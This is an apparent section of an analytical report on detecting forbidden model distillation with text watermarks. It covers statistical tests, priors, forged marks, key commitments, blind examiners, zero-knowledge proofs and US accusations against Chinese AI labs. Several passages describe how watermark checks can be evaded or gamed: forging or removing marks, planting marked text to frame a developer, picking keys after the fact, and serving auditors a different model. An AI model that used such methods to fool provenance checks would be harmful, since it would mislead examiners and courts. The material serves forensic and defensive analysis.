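The tests described so far measure whether a suspect model's behaviour depends on a secret key or a planted item. Accusing someone of forbidden distillation means claiming much more, and each further claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The suspect's text or predictions carry the provider's mark | A small p-value from a correctly run test |
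| The suspect trained on marked text | The same p-value, if the provider can rule out other ways for the mark to get there |
| The developer collected that text from the provider | Account logs, account-specific marks, or a close match with text that only one customer received |
| The developer did this deliberately and without permission | Contracts, account records, internal messages |

### What the p-value rules out

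Sander and colleagues prove that if a model did not train on the provider's marked text, its count of green tokens has a known chance distribution, as long as the tester follows their rules against repetition and copying. A tiny p-value is therefore evidence that the model trained on such text, but it doesn't show who supplied the text or why.

Chang and colleagues go further and write that a suspect's text can only depend on the key because of distillation. That was true in their experiments, because they controlled what each student learned from. Outside the laboratory, a suspect with web search might quote marked pages. A service might also pass its customers' questions to the teacher and return the teacher's answers, without training on anything. This kind of relay is easy to recognise because its text would carry the mark at full strength. An ordinary detector could find the mark in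 a few hundred tokens, whereas it usually takes hundreds of thousands of tokens of a student's text.

An extremely small p-value doesn't rule out a mistake in the test. When Sander's team left out the rule against copying, they got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a student model that had not been trained on the watermarked text. Once the probability of coincidence is below one in a million, a false alarm is more likely to come from a mistake in the test, and a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ doesn't make that any less likely than one of 10⁻¹⁰ does.

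### From a p-value to a degree of belief

The probability that a flagged model is a student of the teacher depends on the test's false-positive rate, its detection rate, and how likely distillation was before the test (the prior). A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore does not mean that this probability is 99.9%.

Suppose a provider runs the gradient test with a three-token window on 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are distilled. In the largest trial, this test detected 45% of distilled models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, it would flag 450 of the distilled models and 9 of the other 9,000, so 98% of the flagged models would be distilled. If only 100 of the 10,000 were distilled, it would flag 45 of them and about 10 others, and that share would drop to 82%.

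| Probability of distillation before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 6% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 0.06% |

A positive result multiplies the prior odds of distillation by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 450 here. The prior odds matter most when a provider tests every model on the market without a particular reason to suspect any of them.

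The factor of 450 is also optimistic, because the students in that trial trained only on marked mathematics and were tested on similar problems. When Chang and colleagues asked easier school mathematics questions instead, the same test detected 1% of students. A low detection rate weakens positive results as well as negative ones, so a positive result here would multiply the odds by only 10 and raise a 10% prior to 53%. For students with a marked share of 10% or less, the test did no better than chance, so a positive result would not change the odds at all.

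The false-positive rate is also uncertain. At a nominal rate of 5%, the worst of 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter of innocent samples. If a provider's key also had five times the nominal rate at the stricter threshold, a positive result would raise a 1% prior probability to 48% instead of 82%.

### Testing many models

A provider that tests 50 models on five subjects each runs 250 tests. If none of the models was trained on the provider's text, and the tests are independent with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%.

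The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the provider should accuse a suspect only if the p-value is 0.05/250, or 0.0002, or lower. The gradient test can't produce a p-value that small with 999 decoy keys. It needs 4,999, which would take about 2,250 hours of processing per subject. But a key that ranks first among 5,000 also ranks first among any 1,000 of them that include it, so the provider can start with 999 decoys and add the others only for subjects where the real key ranks first for some suspect. This saves most of the processing time without raising the error rate.

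However, the 250 tests share a key, and an unlucky key tends to flag several innocent models at once, so a second positive result is not independent confirmation of the first. The Bonferroni correction still holds despite this dependence, but only as an average over all the keys the provider might have drawn. Retesting a flagged suspect with new questions guards against a false positive caused by the original questions, but not one caused by the key. A provider that changes its key could test for each key separately, which would give better confirmation if the suspect trained on text produced with more than one key.

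Other choices also add tests, though less obviously. Chang and colleagues found that the token test's detection rate peaks within about the first half million tokens of a suspect's text and then declines. A provider that tries several text lengths, system prompts, temperatures or detectors and reports the smallest p-value has run several tests. It should fix these settings in advance or count every combination it tries as a separate test.

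### Marked text on the public web

Even a true positive may have an innocent explanation, since a developer can pick up marked text without ever using the teacher, most obviously from the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of two AI detectors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

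Other measurements differ because they count different things. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. That is the share flagged by one detector, without correction for its errors. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was over a third, but only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random sample of the web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has written about half of new English-language articles since early 2025.

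None of these studies looked for watermarks, and most of the AI text they found probably has none, because few providers marked text before August 2026. Marked text will quickly become more common. If the AI share of the web keeps growing by 8 percentage points a year, Claude writes a tenth of the new AI text, and all of that text is watermarked, then about 0.8% of web text would be marked Claude text after one year. A pretraining set of 20 trillion tokens would then contain 160 billion tokens of it, slightly more than the previous section's estimate for the largest alleged distillation campaign.

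This is a rough upper estimate, because many of the pages contain only some AI text and developers discard much of what they crawl. Developers may also prefer well-linked sites, where Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites. But even a tenth of the estimate would be 16 billion tokens.

A sensitive test might detect this. In Kirchenbauer's experiment with green lists, marked passages contained about 80% green tokens instead of 50%. If 0.8% of a model's training text had that excess and the model reproduced the overall rate exactly, it would pick green tokens 50.24% of the time instead of 50%. By the formula in the previous section, 1.2 million scored tokens would give a p-value of one in a million. Claude's watermark is a different kind and may well be fainter, and later training would weaken it further. Still, the calculation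 suggests that ordinary web crawling could soon produce a positive result by itself.

DeepSeek has offered this kind of explanation for unmarked text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the company trained its base model on web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek clearly benefits if people believe this account, but the measurements of the web make the indirect route plausible.

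### Datasets, licences and chains of models

Developers also buy training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it gets some of its data from outside suppliers under legal agreements. A supplier, or the people it hires, could include a teacher model's outputs without telling the buyer. Sander and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers paid to write text sometimes used ChatGPT to do the work.

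A test for the mark gives the same result whether or not the training was legitimate. A provider may have licensed a customer to train on its outputs. Or a developer may have used Claude to translate documents written by people, which leaves the mark in the translations. Whether training on those translations breaks a contract depends on the contract's terms.

A mark can also pass through an intermediate model. Suppose one company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model's weights, and a second company trains on that model's answers without knowing its origin. The second company's model could then carry Claude's mark even though nobody there used Claude. Such chains are common. For example, the main teacher in Chang's experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

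A mark can pass down a chain of models if the first student writes marked text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a student can do this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 640,000 marked passages, about 164 million tokens, then ran the ordinary text detector on 200-token passages the student wrote without watermarking software.

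| Watermark | Teacher's median p-value | Student's median p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, same for every token | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green lists, 1-token window | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green lists, 2-token window | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max, 2-token window | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max, 4-token window | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

With green lists and a one-token window, these p-values correspond to excesses of about 8.6 standard deviations for the teacher and 4.8 for the student, so the student kept a little over half of the mark's strength. If a second student kept the same fraction of the first student's mark, it would still have almost a third of the original strength, and about 600 tokens of its text would give a p-value of one in a million. No published experiment seems to have followed a text watermark to a second student. These students also trained only on marked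 text, which makes the mark much stronger than it would be if a commercial developer mixed marked text with other text. With a four-token window, even the first student kept little of the mark.

### How indirect exposure changes the arithmetic

The earlier calculation assumed that every suspect model was either distilled or innocent. Including models that picked up marked text indirectly can change the result a great deal. The next table keeps the 10% prior, the 45% detection rate for distilled models and the 0.1% false-positive rate for models with no exposure. Each cell gives the probability that a flagged model was distilled directly.

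| How often an indirectly exposed model tests positive | If 20% of suspects had indirect exposure | If 80% did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 94% | 85% |
| 10% | 68% | 36% |

Nobody has measured the rate in the first column. Chang and colleagues measured their false-positive rate only on models that had never been trained on marked text.

As marking spreads, models trained without any marked text will become rare. The provider could then compare a suspect with other recent models to see whether its mark is unusually strong, rather than whether it has one at all. But that comparison assumes that an innocent suspect would have taken in about as much marked web text as the others. The provider would therefore have to guess how an innocent model would behave, which a random key otherwise makes unnecessary.

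### Telling the routes apart

The strength of the mark doesn't reliably show how the marked text reached the model. A faint mark could come from text picked up from the web, or from deliberate distillation followed by more training. In Chang's trials, changing only the number of added weights raised the detection rate from 16% to 100% with the same marked text.

A less sensitive test may be better at telling direct distillation from web exposure. The open-weight token test can detect a mark in a tiny fraction of the training data when the provider has the text, whereas the gradient test needed well over 10% of the data to be marked. If that also holds for commercial models, a positive gradient test would be hard to explain by marked text picked up from the web. The evidence comes from small student models trained on 1,900 traces each.

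The subject on which the mark appears can also help distinguish direct collection from other explanations. The gradient test rarely detected students outside the kind of mathematics they had trained on, and Chang and colleagues conclude that a positive result shows on which subject the suspect's text carries the mark. The token test is less specific: with a one-token window at the 5% level, it detected 50% of the same students on code and 35% on school mathematics. If a provider's logs show suspicious accounts collecting solutions to one kind of problem, and the suspect carries the mark on that subject and not on others, the match supports direct collection. Web exposure should leave traces on whatever subjects people publish AI text about, but a purchased dataset could be as specialised as a distillation campaign.

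Checking a model for several providers' marks might show whether its marked text came from the web or by another route. If it came from the web, the model should carry traces of Claude, Gemini and other marked models, roughly in proportion to how much text each has written there. A strong mark from only one provider would be harder to explain by web text. The providers would have to cooperate on the test, because each holds its own key.

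A provider could also use different keys for different channels, such as its chat app and API. If it marked reasoning traces with their own key and never showed them to customers, people could not ordinarily post them online. Detecting that key's watermark in a suspect model would then point to someone having extracted the traces. This is only a suggestion, and each extra key would require correcting for more tests.

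The most specific evidence is a mark unique to one account, such as a canary output containing a number used for no other account. It would show which account received the text, but the account's owner might have published it, sold it or had it stolen. A provider with logs can look for a similar link without a canary, by checking whether the suspect model shows a stronger watermark signal on the answers one account received than on comparable answers sent to others. If the model had memorised those particular answers, the web or a different customer would be a less likely source. This would not show whether the account's owner knew that someone would train on them.

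### Forged marks and planted evidence

People can also create misleading evidence on purpose. Gu and colleagues trained a student model to imitate the watermark of a chat model that refused harmful requests. The student gave harmful answers to 71% of the test questions and the chat model gave none, yet testing the student's harmful answers for the chat model's watermark produced a median p-value of 0.002. They conclude that nobody should use a watermark to blame a specific model for a text.

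Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) found in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* that such forgeries can be recognised. A forger without the key knows only the token choices it has seen in marked text, so its text favours green tokens more strongly after common word sequences than after rare ones. The real watermarking software does not produce this difference in the same way. With 3,000 tokens, their test caught more than 90% of forgeries from two methods while wrongly flagging about 1% of genuine text as forged. With 500 tokens, it caught between 16% and 62%, depending on the method and the window. They expect that a forger with a better way of learning which tokens the key favours might avoid detection, and their test can't detect forgeries made with a leaked key.

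Even if nobody forged the marked text, someone could still have used it to frame the developer. Any customer of the teacher can get genuinely marked text and could put it where another developer is likely to collect it. Any mark that developer's model picked up from the text would be real. Only records of where the developer got its training data could settle such a case. Gloaguen and colleagues also note that where a mark identifies the customer, a forger could use it to incriminate a particular user.

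The accuser may be dishonest as well. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that common methods for proving model theft let a malicious accuser win against independently developed models. The accuser supplies the test inputs and can choose ones to which unrelated models respond alike. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates the problem for three methods and finds that an accuser can make such false claims even against models that appear after the evidence was registered. It proposes comparing the suspect model's answers with a specific target instead of with the accuser's own model.

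A keyed test has a similar weakness. Among 1,000 keys, one always ranks first, so a provider that picks its key after looking at the suspect model can get the best possible result against any model. Even if the key is chosen beforehand, a dishonest provider could pick one that flags innocent models unusually often. The p-value is valid only if the provider drew its key at random and used it before the suspect's developer trained the model.

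### What a negative result leaves open

If the prior probability that a model was distilled is 10%, a negative result from the gradient test lowers it only to about 6%, because the test misses 55% of distilled models even under favourable conditions. With a one-token window, it detected 79% of distilled models, so a negative result would lower the probability to 2.3%. After further fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics, the same test detected only 3%, so a negative result would lower the probability only to 9.7%.

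The teacher's text may not have carried a detectable mark. Anthropic says possible reasons include text written before marking began, short passages, and heavy editing.

Repeating the test on more subjects helps only if at least one of them is close to what the student learned. Otherwise, five negative results are little more informative than one. Chang and colleagues say a low score means the test found nothing on that subject, "not that the model is clean".

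A negative result is stronger evidence when the provider has the suspect model's weights and the outputs it believes the developer used. Chang's open-weight test reached detection rates of 97% and 73% after further fine-tuning. At those rates, a negative result would lower a 10% prior probability of training to 0.3% and 2.9%, respectively. But it would be evidence only against training on those particular outputs, and the developer could have collected others through accounts the provider never identified.

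## Can someone else check the result without trusting the accuser?

A provider that accuses a rival of distillation normally owns the key, runs the test and announces the result. Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs the key. But *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that a detector contains information that helps people remove or forge the mark. The provider therefore has good reason to keep the detector secret, and others then have to trust a company that gains from a positive result. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe a similar conflict of interest in court, where a company accused of producing harmful text would be the only one able to say whether the text carries its mark.

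In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much disclosure helps an attacker. In one test, attackers tried to forge a Gumbel-max watermark by changing up to about a tenth of the words in a text. They succeeded with 0.2% of texts without a detector, 0.3% with a detector that answered only yes or no, and 56% with one that showed the score of every token. Removal depended less on disclosure, since rephrasing without a detector already removed the watermark from 70% of texts. The main danger of publishing a key that is still in use is therefore forgery.

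If the key is secret, a dishonest provider can also choose it after seeing the suspect's text, which invalidates p-values such as the one Xu and colleagues derive for fingerprinting. If the provider tries 1,000 keys on an innocent model, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one with a p-value of 0.001 or lower. It can't realistically reach a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ by trying keys, but it could still get a very misleading result if it also chooses the scoring rule after seeing the text.

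### Committing to a key

A provider can show that it didn't choose its key after the fact by publishing a commitment to the key before it releases any marked text. It joins the key to a long random number, computes a hash of the two and publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the key. If the provider later shows a court the key and the random number, the court can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The provider can't feasibly find a different key that gives the same hash.

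In *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the provider signs and publishes a record that commits it to a key, the window length, the share of green tokens, the rule for repeated tokens, and the statistical test and its threshold. The record also states which outputs the provider will mark. For a distillation test, the record would also need to cover the subject, how the examiner picks questions and how much text to score.

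Even with commitments, a provider could publish hashes of 1,000 keys and later reveal only the key that happens to flag its rival. The record therefore has to list every key in use, and the provider has to correct its p-values for all of them.

The provider could also search for a key that flags innocent models unusually often, then commit to it. To prevent this, the provider could commit to a secret number, wait for a public random event such as a lottery draw, and use a hash of the number and the draw's result as its key. The provider can't predict the draw, and the key stays secret because nobody else knows the number.

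Even then, the audience has to trust the provider not to use the key for anything else. Luan and colleagues state that a mark is evidence of origin only if the key stays within the declared system. A provider that secretly marked other text and put it where rivals collect data could get a positive result even if the test was run correctly.

### A neutral examiner who works blind

The provider can give the key to a neutral examiner instead of showing it to everyone. Chang and colleagues say that an authorised third party could run their gradient test. The test is easy to run blind because it treats the real key exactly like the decoys. One person can draw the decoys, shuffle the real key among them and number them all. A second person then runs the test without knowing which key is real. The provider should not supply the decoys, since it could pick ones it knows rank low.

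Keeping the provider out of the test itself is harder. The test compares the suspect's answers with answers the teacher generates under each of the 1,000 keys, and normally only the provider can run the teacher. The provider knows which key is real, so if it generates those answers, it could make the real key's answers resemble the suspect's, for example by giving the teacher different instructions. The examiner therefore needs to run the teacher, perhaps on a sealed server that the provider supplies, though a company that guards its model closely may refuse to allow this.

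Decoy keys don't reveal every mistake. In the open-weight token test, an examiner who forgets the rule against copying can get a tiny p-value for the real key and ordinary ones for the decoys, even if the suspect is innocent.

The examiner can catch this by testing innocent models alongside the suspect, as in a police line-up. Models whose weights were public before the provider first used the key are a good choice, because they can't have trained on text marked with it. The line-up should also include a student trained on the teacher's unmarked text.

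### Retiring a key and publishing it

A provider that changes keys regularly can publish the old ones. For example, it could use a key from January to June and publish it a year later. Anyone who has the suspect model's weights, or a stored sample of its answers, could then check the key against the published hash and run the token test.

After publication, however, anyone can write text with the old mark, so a model trained later could carry it without any contact with the provider. An examiner therefore has to store the suspect's weights or answers before publication. The mark also no longer shows the origin of older text that carries it, which is a real drawback for a provider that marks text to comply with EU law. And a developer that hasn't yet used the text it collected could find the marked passages and leave them out. The provider should therefore delay publication for longer than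 developers usually take to turn collected text into a released model.

Changing the key often also weakens the evidence. If a developer collects equal amounts of text in two periods with different keys, each key marks only half of it. If the excess of green tokens also halves, a test for one key needs four times as many scored tokens.

Milis and colleagues instead propose publishing only half of a watermark. *TextSeal* already switches at random between two keys, so a provider that uses them equally often can publish one and keep the other secret. The teacher's text then scores about the same under both keys, while a forger who knows only the public key mainly raises the score under that key. Their test for this imbalance detected most forgeries made with their strongest forgery method.

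The same comparison might work on models. A student of the teacher should carry both marks, and a model trained on forged text should carry mainly the public one. But the *TextSeal* distillation experiment used the keys in a 10:90 mix, and nobody seems to have tested for each mark separately in a student trained on text split evenly between the keys.

### Proving the result without showing the key

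A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies this to text watermarks, with a court case as its main example. The provider commits to its key in advance. It later publishes the number of green tokens in a text, with a proof that it counted them using the committed key. Anyone can check the proof and calculate the p-value from the count.

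Preparing the proof for 2,000 tokens took about 30 seconds with green lists and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. Tests for distillation score far more text, such as the 600,000 tokens in Sander and colleagues' text-only test. If the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a proof for that test would take about two and a half hours with green lists and 15 hours with SynthID-Text, which seems short enough for a legal dispute.

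The provider has to plan for this before marking any text, because *PVMark* replaces the watermark's usual hash with one that suits such proofs. The proof covers only the count, so it doesn't show that the suspect wrote the text or that the provider chose the text fairly. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) describes a similar proof that a hidden signature in program code matches the owner's, without revealing the signature.

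Nobody seems to have produced such a proof for text written by a student model. There is no obvious obstacle to producing one for the token test, since *PVMark* uses ordinary kinds of watermark that students are known to inherit. Its green lists have a one-token window, which students learn well, but its SynthID-Text version has a four-token window, which they probably learn poorly. A proof for the gradient test would have to cover a neural network's calculations for 1,000 keys and would presumably take far more computation.

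*VOW* keeps the text secret as well as the key. The examiner pairs each token with the window before it, disguises the pairs mathematically and sends them to the provider. The provider applies its key to them and returns the results with a proof that it used the committed key. The examiner removes the disguise, sees which tokens are green and calculates the p-value. The provider can refuse to answer, but a false answer would fail the examiner's check of the proof. With the text and the examiner's records, a court can later confirm the result without the key or the provider's help.

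Checking 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds, not counting network delays, so 600,000 tokens would take little more than a minute. The watermark lowered the teacher's score on GSM8K from 81% to 78%. It uses a green list with a two-token window, like the one in Sander and colleagues' main experiment. A student model should therefore inherit it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

However, every answer reveals whether a token is green. Luan and colleagues show that someone without the key can use enough queries to assemble text that passes the test. A provider would therefore have to restrict the service to people it trusts.

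### Signatures that anyone can check

Fairoze and colleagues avoid a shared secret by hiding a digital signature in the text. Such a signature involves two keys, a private one that creates signatures and a public one that can only check them. The scheme works as follows:

1. The teacher writes the first stretch of text as usual, and the software uses the private key to sign a hash of it.
2. The software turns the signature into a string of ones and zeros. For each of these bits, the teacher redrafts the next few tokens until their hash matches the bit.
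3. Anyone with the public key can recompute the hashes, read the signature and check that it belongs to the first stretch.

Publishing the public key doesn't let anyone forge the mark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls this scheme the first publicly detectable one and extends it so the mark can also identify a user.

Unfortunately, the property that prevents forgery should also prevent a student from inheriting the mark. Each passage needs its own signature, which only the holder of the private key can calculate, so the marked text contains no lasting preference for a student to learn. Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody without the private key can feasibly write a text that passes the check unless it shares a long run of tokens with genuine marked text. A student also lacks the key, so its text could pass only by repeating a long marked passage word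 for word. No published experiment seems to have tried the scheme on a student, but the proof leaves little doubt that a student's new text would fail the check.

The scheme also isn't practical yet. A signature takes up about 1,000 tokens, and when Luan and colleagues tried the scheme on a 3-billion-parameter model, its GSM8K score fell from 81% to 1.4%. Milis and colleagues also considered newer versions and conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

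### Is the tested model the one that customers use?

Besides checking the key and the calculation, an examiner needs to know that the text came from the suspect model. A dishonest accuser could edit the model's answers, keep only those with many green tokens, or mix in text from its own teacher model. The examiner can prevent this by querying the suspect model directly. If the developer also signs each answer digitally, it can't later deny that its service produced the answer.

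When the weights are public, anyone can compare file hashes to confirm they are testing the same model, though the developer's chat service may run a different one. A developer that knows about the audit could also give the examiner's account a model that wasn't trained on the accuser's text. Luan and colleagues mention that customers of an AI service may unknowingly get answers from a worse model than they expect, and switching models for an examiner would be no harder.

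The examiner can make this difficult by using ordinary accounts over several weeks and comparing the answers with those other customers receive. A model words its answers differently each time, so the comparison is itself a statistical test and could miss a small change to the model. Inspecting the servers would give better evidence but requires the developer's consent or a court order.

### How an accused developer could defend itself

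Companies accused of distillation "lack ways of self-certification", according to a poster by Xu, Robey and colleagues. A negative test result doesn't help them much, because the tests miss many distilled models.

The developer's clearest defence is to show that its model is older than the provider's key. If the developer published a hash of the model's weights before the provider first used the key, the model can't have learned from text marked with that key. A positive result must then be an error or a coincidence.

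For a newer model, the developer can offer its training data for inspection. A watermark is much easier to find in text than in a model trained on that text. *VOW* suits this task because Luan and colleagues designed it for organisations that want to check their own confidential documents, so the developer could scan its data without showing it to the provider.

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of fine-tuning text and divides them into 20 million passages of 500 tokens. With a false-positive threshold of 1 in 100,000, about 200 passages would test positive by chance. If 1% of the passages carried the mark, about 200,000 would test positive. The scan would take about two weeks on one machine at the speed Luan and colleagues measured.

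But a clean scan clears only the data the developer presents. The developer might have left out the marked text or rewritten it before training, and rewriting greatly weakened every watermark that Luan and colleagues tried. The developer also depends on its accuser, the provider, because only the provider can answer the queries.

The developer could link the data to the model by publishing hashes of the data and of several versions of the model saved during training. An examiner could then choose two consecutive versions, repeat the training from the earlier one on the declared data, and compare the resulting weights with those of the later one. Small numerical differences between machines would prevent an exact match, so a little undeclared text might go unnoticed.

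For a small fine-tuned model, the examiner could repeat the fine-tuning and run the watermark test on the copy. If the released model shows a clear mark and the copy doesn't, the developer probably didn't declare everything it used. If both show it, the mark comes from the declared data or from the model the developer started with. The developer can then try to show how the marked text got there. Repeating the training of a frontier model would be far too expensive.

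### An audit from commitment to verdict

The following imaginary audit combines several of these methods. The suspect is a chatbot that customers can reach only through an API, and the teacher's watermark has a one-token window.

1. In January, the provider publishes a hash of a secret number, and the next day's lottery draw supplies the rest of the key. The public record names the gradient test, mathematics as the subject and a p-value threshold of 0.001. Only the provider holds the key. It could still leak the key or secretly mark other text with it.

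2. From February, the provider marks everything the teacher writes. An examiner buys some answers through ordinary accounts and stores them, to check later that they carry the committed key's mark. The provider could leave some customers' text unmarked, but this would only weaken its own case.

3. In October, the provider names the suspect. Without warning the developer, the examiner puts 1,900 mathematics questions to the suspect and to nine public models that are older than the key. The examiner holds all the answers and replaces the models' names with letters. The developer could still recognise the accounts and switch to a clean model.

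4. The provider gives the key and the secret number to the examiner's clerk, who checks them against the published hash and lottery draw and then shuffles the key among 999 decoys. An analyst receives 1,000 numbered keys, ten lettered sets of answers and a sealed server that runs the teacher. The provider could have put an altered teacher on the server. A dishonest analyst could also identify the real key by checking which of the 1,000 matches a page of the teacher's published text, so blinding protects against bias but not against fraud.

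5. The analyst files all the rankings with a court before the clerk reveals anything. Key 417 ranks first for set D and between 80th and 900th for the other nine. The clerk then reveals that key 417 is the real one and set D came from the suspect, which gives a p-value of 0.001. The other sets show no sign that this key ranks high for every model, although nine models are too few to rule out an unlucky key. The clerk and the analyst could have colluded, so the court keeps copies of everything they used.

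6. The examiner reports that the suspect's mathematics answers appear to depend on the provider's key. If the provider could have tested 50 models in private before naming one, the chance of a false accusation somewhere among them is up to 5%. A court may find that too high, and using 4,999 decoys could lower it to 1%. The developer can now offer its training data, or argue that the marked text reached it indirectly.

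7. A year later, the provider retires the key and publishes it with the secret number, and the court releases the stored answers. Anyone can now check the hash and run the token test, though that test may miss a mark that the gradient test found. Repeating the gradient test would still require the teacher, which the provider is unlikely to publish.

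## Could this kind of evidence be used between states?

A state could use tests for marked text to support an accusation that another state's developers copied a model, like the accusations the United States has made against Chinese companies since 2025. States could also agree to limit the training of new models while existing ones continue to serve customers, and use the tests to check that nobody uses those models' output as training text.

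### The American accusations

Distillation matters to governments partly because it could undercut American limits on selling advanced chips to China (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026). When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. According to the legal site Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

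In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accounts of such campaigns. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and said it had identified them from internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the companies themselves had judged both that distillation took place and that it broke the terms of service.

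In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. In July, he and other officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3.

The most detailed government accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, and say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this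 last claim is an inference, and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the company's accusations to seven Chinese labs. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days.

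Some details in the agencies' advisory don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 after their first release, so these two models could have contributed to an update, but not by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

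The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and it describes attempts on Fable only by Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. The agencies may have other sources or may have made careless mistakes. Outsiders can't tell which, because the records are not public.

### The Chinese replies

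China's Foreign Ministry has rejected the accusations without discussing their details. The day after the agencies' advisory, its spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

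Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the accusation about Kimi K3 more specifically (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Anthropic dates Fable 5's launch to 9 June, which would have left Moonshot five weeks. That is probably still too short to pretrain a frontier model, but a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model much faster, and the accusation requires only fine-tuning.

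Other AI experts objected that the officials had given no evidence. They also argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property, because nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. A marked-text test could help answer the first objection but not the second.

Some evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes from Chinese academic and industry papers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) examines papers that describe the practice, including its unauthorised forms. These papers make the general accusation more plausible, but they don't show which model's outputs a particular commercial model was trained on.

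### What a marked-text test would have added

No public accusation appears to have included a test for marked text. Such a test was hardly possible for Claude, because nearly all of the alleged activity came before Anthropic began marking text. The agencies also list several Gemini models among those copied, so Google might have been able to try one if its mark covered API text.

The next major Kimi model may offer a better opportunity. Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months, so the next would come in early 2027. The company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

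A test on the finished model would fill a real gap in the evidence. In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describe four kinds of signal that reveal distillation:

- what the prompts ask for
- who sends them
- where on the network they come from
- how the accounts behave over time

All four come from the records of whoever handles the requests. Resellers can hide the customer's identity and location. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't show their inputs and outputs to the companies that make the models. If a developer spreads its requests across several services, each service has a record of only some of them. But a mark in the finished model would be detectable however the developer had obtained the text.

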